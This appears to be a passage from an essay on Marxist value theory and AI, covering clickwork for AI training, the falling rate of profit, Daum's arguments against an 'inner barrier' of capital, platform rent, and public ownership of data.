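Much of this labor may be temporary. Böckler Impuls' *Wer den Algorithmus füttert* (2019) reported that labeling platforms were using more AI and that machines could already do parts of the job. Since then, developers have found ways to do without many of the human answers. A strong model can write practice questions for a weaker one, or compare two answers and pick the better one by following written instructions. In mathematics and programming, often no one has to judge the answer. The Chinese company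 DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained a model to reason by giving it problems with known solutions and programming tasks with automatic tests, and rewarding correct results.

Clickworkers also use AI. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of them had used a language model. If workers submit a chatbot's answers, clients have little reason to hire them instead of using the chatbot directly.

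Casilli takes the opposite view. He told Kill in January 2024 that more AI will need more human labor because AI systems can't train and check themselves. Models now do a good deal of both, so his reason no longer holds in general, but his conclusion could still be right. If a new system needs only a tenth as many human labels as its predecessor, but companies build twenty times as many systems, they will need twice as many labels. Some judgments are also hard to automate because the right answer depends on what particular people say or want. Casilli notes that companies pay more for clickworkers who speak Swiss German, and moderators have to keep up with new slang.

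His fieldwork shows that companies depended on a great many people and paid them little, but it doesn't show that the need for these workers grows with AI. To show that, he would have to compare total hours of data work over several years, and the interview contains no such figures.

Reports from 2025 suggest that the work is shifting to specialists. *Business Insider* reported in September that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 generalist data annotators while planning to expand its team of specialists tenfold. A month later, *TechCrunch* reported that Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI, was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. These experts write difficult questions, or lists of criteria that a model can use to grade thousands of answers.

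Spending on human work can therefore rise while the amount of work falls. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours, compared with 750,000 at the $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. So evidence that AI companies are spending more on data workers would not show that they need more of them, or that someone who labels traffic lights in Antananarivo is better off. Some of the graduates Casilli's team met there could presumably do expert work too, if someone offered it to them at an expert's rate.

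## Whether value can survive automation

Marx's theory has an odd consequence if machines keep taking over human work. Firms automate to raise their profits, but in doing so they may destroy the source of profit. The argument has three premises:

- Only living labor adds new value, and all profit comes out of that value.
- Competition forces firms to replace workers with machines.
- Firms can't make up for the lost labor forever by expanding or by paying their remaining workers less.

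In his English essay, Daum follows the argument to its end point, where firms have shifted so much of their spending to machines that they need no workers at all. Then nobody produces surplus value, and capital "can no longer produce a profit". He calls this limit the "inner frontier" of capital, while other writers call it the inner barrier.

### The falling rate of profit

An example with invented numbers (not Daum's) shows how this is supposed to work. A firm spends 60 on constant capital and 20 on wages. Its workers add 40 of new value, so the product is worth 100 and the firm makes 20 on an outlay of 80.

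| | Constant capital | Wages | Profit | Sales | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 60 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 25% |
| One firm automates first | 65 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 33% |
| Every firm has automated | 65 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 13% |
| Wages then fall by 15% | 65 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 85 | 16% |
| No workers are left | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0% |

As in the bakery example, the first firm to halve its labor benefits only until its rivals do the same. The price then drops from 100 to 85, and every firm earns less than before.

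Lower wages can offset part of this. The product has become 15 percent cheaper, and if the same is true of everything workers buy, they can live as well as before on 8.5. But wages would have to fall to 3 to bring the profit rate back to 25 percent. Firms can also expand, but a firm that doubles its output has to lay out 150 instead of 80 to make a profit of 20 again.

In Marx's account, profit falls even though wages do not rise. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* contrasts this with the view of the earlier economist David Ricardo, who attributed falling profits to rising wages.

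One weakness of the example is that constant capital still costs 65 at the end. The firms that make machines and materials automate too, so their products should also get cheaper. In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs at current prices, the general rate of profit can't fall. Suppose farms grow grain, use it as seed and pay their workers in it. If a farm that used 80 sacks to harvest 100 now uses 75, its rate of profit rises from 25 to 33 percent. It stays there even after every other farm has copied the method, whatever happens to the price of grain. Some Marxists reply that real wages do rise, or that firms bought their machines at the old, higher prices. But automation alone doesn't have to push the rate of profit down while people are still working.

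Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines production with no workers at all. A robot works ten hours a day, spending four maintaining and reproducing itself and six making something to sell. Since the robot costs nothing to replace, competition pushes the price of the product down to zero, leaving the owner with plenty of useful goods but no profit. This argument assumes that anyone can get such a robot and the land, metal and energy it needs. If a few companies control these, they can keep charging for the product.

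### Daum's answer

Daum accepts that labor might shrink this far, but not that capitalism would end as a result. In the introduction on the bpb site, he lists more than a century of forecasts of its end, all of which, he writes, have so far proved an embarrassment. Karl Kautsky and Rosa Luxemburg thought capitalism was running out of new markets to conquer. Lenin described imperialism as its last stage, and Ernest Mandel developed a theory of "late capitalism" in the 1970s. In the 1990s, Robert Kurz saw a financial bubble that was about to burst.

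However, Kautsky and Luxemburg forecast that capitalism would run out of colonies, which is a different problem from running out of workers, so their failure is weak evidence about automation. A closer precedent is Henryk Grossmann, who in 1929 extended another economist's table of capitalist growth year by year and found that in the 35th year there was no longer enough surplus value to pay for the required investment. In *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, Fuchs concludes that Paul Mason is the Grossmann of digital Marxism.

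The failed forecasts should count as some evidence against the collapse theory, because otherwise people can defend a theory that sets no date after any number of failures. The world also has far more wage workers now than when Marx wrote, despite a century and a half of automation, because new industries and newly industrialized countries hired people faster than machines replaced them. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a detailed review, reports Caffentzis's related argument that when one sector automates, another becomes more labor-intensive. So the offsetting forces have been strong, but whether they stay that way depends on whether machines can do the new jobs too.

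Mason and Jeremy Rifkin expect no crash. Mason thinks information is too easy to copy and too hard to own for an economy based on it to remain capitalist. Rifkin expects the sharing economy and the internet of things to bring the cost of producing one more item close to zero. Daum answers that companies can instead sell access to music, transport or housing, which he calls "capitalism as a service". He concedes that this may no longer be capitalism if the word means exploiting workers in factories. But companies still accumulate capital, now from shared knowledge, so he says capitalism is intensifying.

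This leaves open where the customers' money comes from if hardly anyone works.

Daum rejects the inner barrier argument in *Das Kapital sind wir*, in passages that Ruhland quotes in BuB. His first reason is that knowledge itself has become a productive force, as Marx's term "general intellect" implies. His second is that innovation, once an exception that competition forced on firms, has become permanent, which turns an occasional source of extra profit into "a continuous source of profit in general".

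In the example, the first firm to automate makes a 33 percent profit until the others catch up. If it has another improvement ready each time, it can stay ahead indefinitely. But a firm can be ahead only if others are behind. Ross makes this point about a company that is the only one to own a certain robot. The company can charge what the product would cost to make without the robot, but it takes the extra profit from its competitors. Permanent innovation can therefore explain why Google stays so profitable, but not how all firms together could make a profit without labor.

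Knowledge doesn't close this gap either, because in Marx's theory it yields more goods per hour but not more value. Ross's example is Albert Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. Einstein's theory transformed industry, but in Marx's terms only his office job contributed to profit.

Perhaps Daum means that value no longer comes from labor. Michael Seemann reads him this way in ctrl-verlust's *An Unsettling Question for Digital Capitalism*. In his summary, Daum holds that innovation creates value, not the production of goods, and that everyone contributes because companies use the data they collect to develop new products. The inner barrier would then disappear, but Daum would need to replace Marx's measure of value.

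### Users' data and platform rent

A more orthodox solution is to treat users as workers. In the English essay, Daum quotes Christian Fuchs, who says that Google's users work for free and create value. Without the web pages they write, there would be nothing to search, and their searches leave data that Google stores. This is hard to reconcile with Daum's claim, in the same essay, that living labor contributes next to nothing. If billions of users are working, capitalism has more living labor than ever and is far from its inner barrier. Graham-Leigh discusses this as a possible objection to her own view that capitalism can't dispense with human labor without being harmed.

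In the 2018 paper, Daum discusses Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor who coined the term "surveillance capitalism". She describes how companies record what people do and use some of the data to improve their services. She calls the rest behavioral surplus. Companies use machine learning to turn this surplus into predictions of what people will do next, and then sell the predictions. Daum notes the obvious analogy to Marx's surplus labor.

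The analogy is loose, because the bakers' surplus labor is the half of the day they work for the owner, while behavioral surplus is the data a company doesn't need for its service. Users aren't paid a wage, so their time doesn't divide into paid and unpaid parts.

A rough calculation also counts against treating all use as labor. Facebook had about 1.5 billion daily users at the end of 2018. If each spent half an hour a day on it and an hour's labor added €20 of value, as in the bakery, they would have added about €5.5 trillion a year, roughly a hundred times Facebook's revenue. Even at €1 an hour, the total would be several times the revenue. Counting only the seconds in which users do something useful, such as naming a face, would give a very small total.

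The rival explanation is that platforms collect rent. A landlord can charge for a field without having made it, and the tenant pays out of what the harvest brings in. Similarly, if the bakery spends €40 a day on online advertising, the money comes out of the €240 of surplus value that its bakers produced. The platform gets a share of that value, whether or not its users work. The German Marxist newspaper junge Welt gives a related account, in which firms face saturated markets and too few profitable investments, so they increasingly compete to sell what they have already produced.

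Revenue per employee can hide such transfers. Seemann points out in the ctrl-verlust essay that Netflix took in $15.7 billion in 2018 with 5,400 employees, while the video-rental chain Blockbuster took in $3.24 billion with 25,000 in its last year. But Netflix's headcount leaves out the actors and film crews at other companies whose work subscribers also pay for.

Some writers describe rent-collecting platforms as "techno-feudalism". An article from the Marxism Research Network criticizes the analogy to feudalism and argues that the underlying issue is the privatization of the general intellect. This is close to Daum's complaint that platforms take knowledge everyone has produced and sell access to it.

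Daum doesn't choose between the two explanations. He seems to treat users as producers when he calls them unpaid workers, as he did to Dietrich, but he sounds more like a critic of landlords when he writes about charging for access. The difference matters for the inner barrier because automating paid jobs need not exhaust value if users create it. If platforms instead collect rent, they depend on surplus value from other firms, and they would have nothing to collect in a fully automated economy.

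### Could AI itself create value?

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff question the premise that only people can add value. In their 2019 book *Inhuman Power*, they consider an AI that could do as wide a range of work as a person. According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, they begin with Marx's reasons for denying that animals work. He thought animals were bound to a few fixed activities, while people plan, learn and can turn to almost anything. By that standard, AlphaGo didn't work either, since it beat the world's best Go players with moves no human would have made but could only play Go. The same standard wouldn't rule out an AI that could move freely from one kind of task to another.

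An AI that a company owns is still constant capital, no matter how capable it is. To add value, it would have to be like Marx's doubly free worker. It would need to be a legal person able to sell its own labor power, and to have no other way to pay for the electricity and computing power that keep it running. Capitalism could then continue, and still produce profit, without human workers.

Ross also thinks that whether workers create value depends on their position in the market, but he uses the point to defend Marx. He is replying to Ian Wright, who argued that only humans add value because they alone are endlessly inventive. That defense gets weaker as AI improves, and Wright himself concluded that an advanced AI would eventually create value. Ross argues that a slave can be as inventive as a wage worker and still produce no surplus value, because a slave has no labor power to sell. The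 AI agents that firms rent today can do many kinds of office work, but on either view they add no value, because they earn no wages and buy nothing for themselves.

The German journal *Exit!*, which Kurz helped to found, defends the conclusion that Daum rejects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Meyer takes up the idea that AI is turning humans into a "discontinued model". He thinks this is increasingly true of people as variable capital, and that capitalism will disappear with them. But he also thinks that AI is a limited tool for recognizing patterns, that self-driving cars are probably an illusion, and that wearing out workers can be cheaper than replacing them. If he were right on these three points, the inner barrier would be far off. But he underestimated AI. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers, which strengthens his case for the barrier.

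Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher of science in Venice, thinks a theory of value can explain only part of automation. In *Theorien der Automatisierung von der industriellen Fabrik bis zu KI-Plattformen*, Pasquinelli (2024) distinguishes this kind of theory from those that start with how people divide up their work and those that start with their resistance. Charles Babbage's calculating machine, for example, followed an existing division of labor. The nineteenth-century inventor based it on a scheme by the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony, who had organized workers like a machine by splitting the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps for them to do by hand.

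In the worked example, the new machine appears only as a rise in constant capital from 60 to 65. This is enough to explain why a firm would buy it, but to explain why it replaces half the workers rather than a tenth, we have to look at how people do the work. Pasquinelli thinks that AI automates small tasks and leaves people to piece the results together, so they end up working more. If so, automation needn't reduce total living labor. Agents that finish whole jobs make this less likely than it seemed in 2024. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) tries to combine the different approaches into what he calls an organic theory of automation.

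### Who should own the general intellect

Daum's political conclusion in 2018 doesn't depend on the inner barrier. He objects that companies use AI to apply the general intellect mainly to predicting purchases. He says more competition and transparency won't change this, and that the left has to raise the question of ownership.

Post-operaist Marxists are more hopeful that knowledge will escape capital's control on its own. They argue that people who work mainly with knowledge and communication are gaining independence from capital. Steinhoff (2019), in *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, tested this by interviewing workers and managers in the AI industry, where such independence should be easiest to find. He concluded that their work remained under capital's control. This supports Daum's view that the general intellect can grow within capitalism without undermining it.

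Daum's public research institution, a "CERN for the digital world", would give everyone access to the world's data collections, the platforms and humanity's accumulated knowledge. It would also be a place to debate what data are for and what goals algorithms should serve. He compares the result to a well-organized public library.

The library comparison already appears in *Das Kapital sind wir*, where Daum applies it to Airbnb's data on urban housing. BuB quotes him as saying that cities, researchers and civil society should be able to use anonymized metadata as freely as a new book in a public library. The 2018 proposal is much broader and doesn't mention anonymity. Opening all of the platforms' data would expose people's messages and movements, so such an institution would need strict rules about who could see what.

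Public ownership would make sense whether users create value or platforms collect rent, because it would either return what users had produced or free them from paying the rent. But it would be expensive. CERN runs on a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, and a single large AI company now spends many times that on data centers. Daum doesn't explain in his paper who would pay, or how governments would get Google and Amazon to hand over their data.
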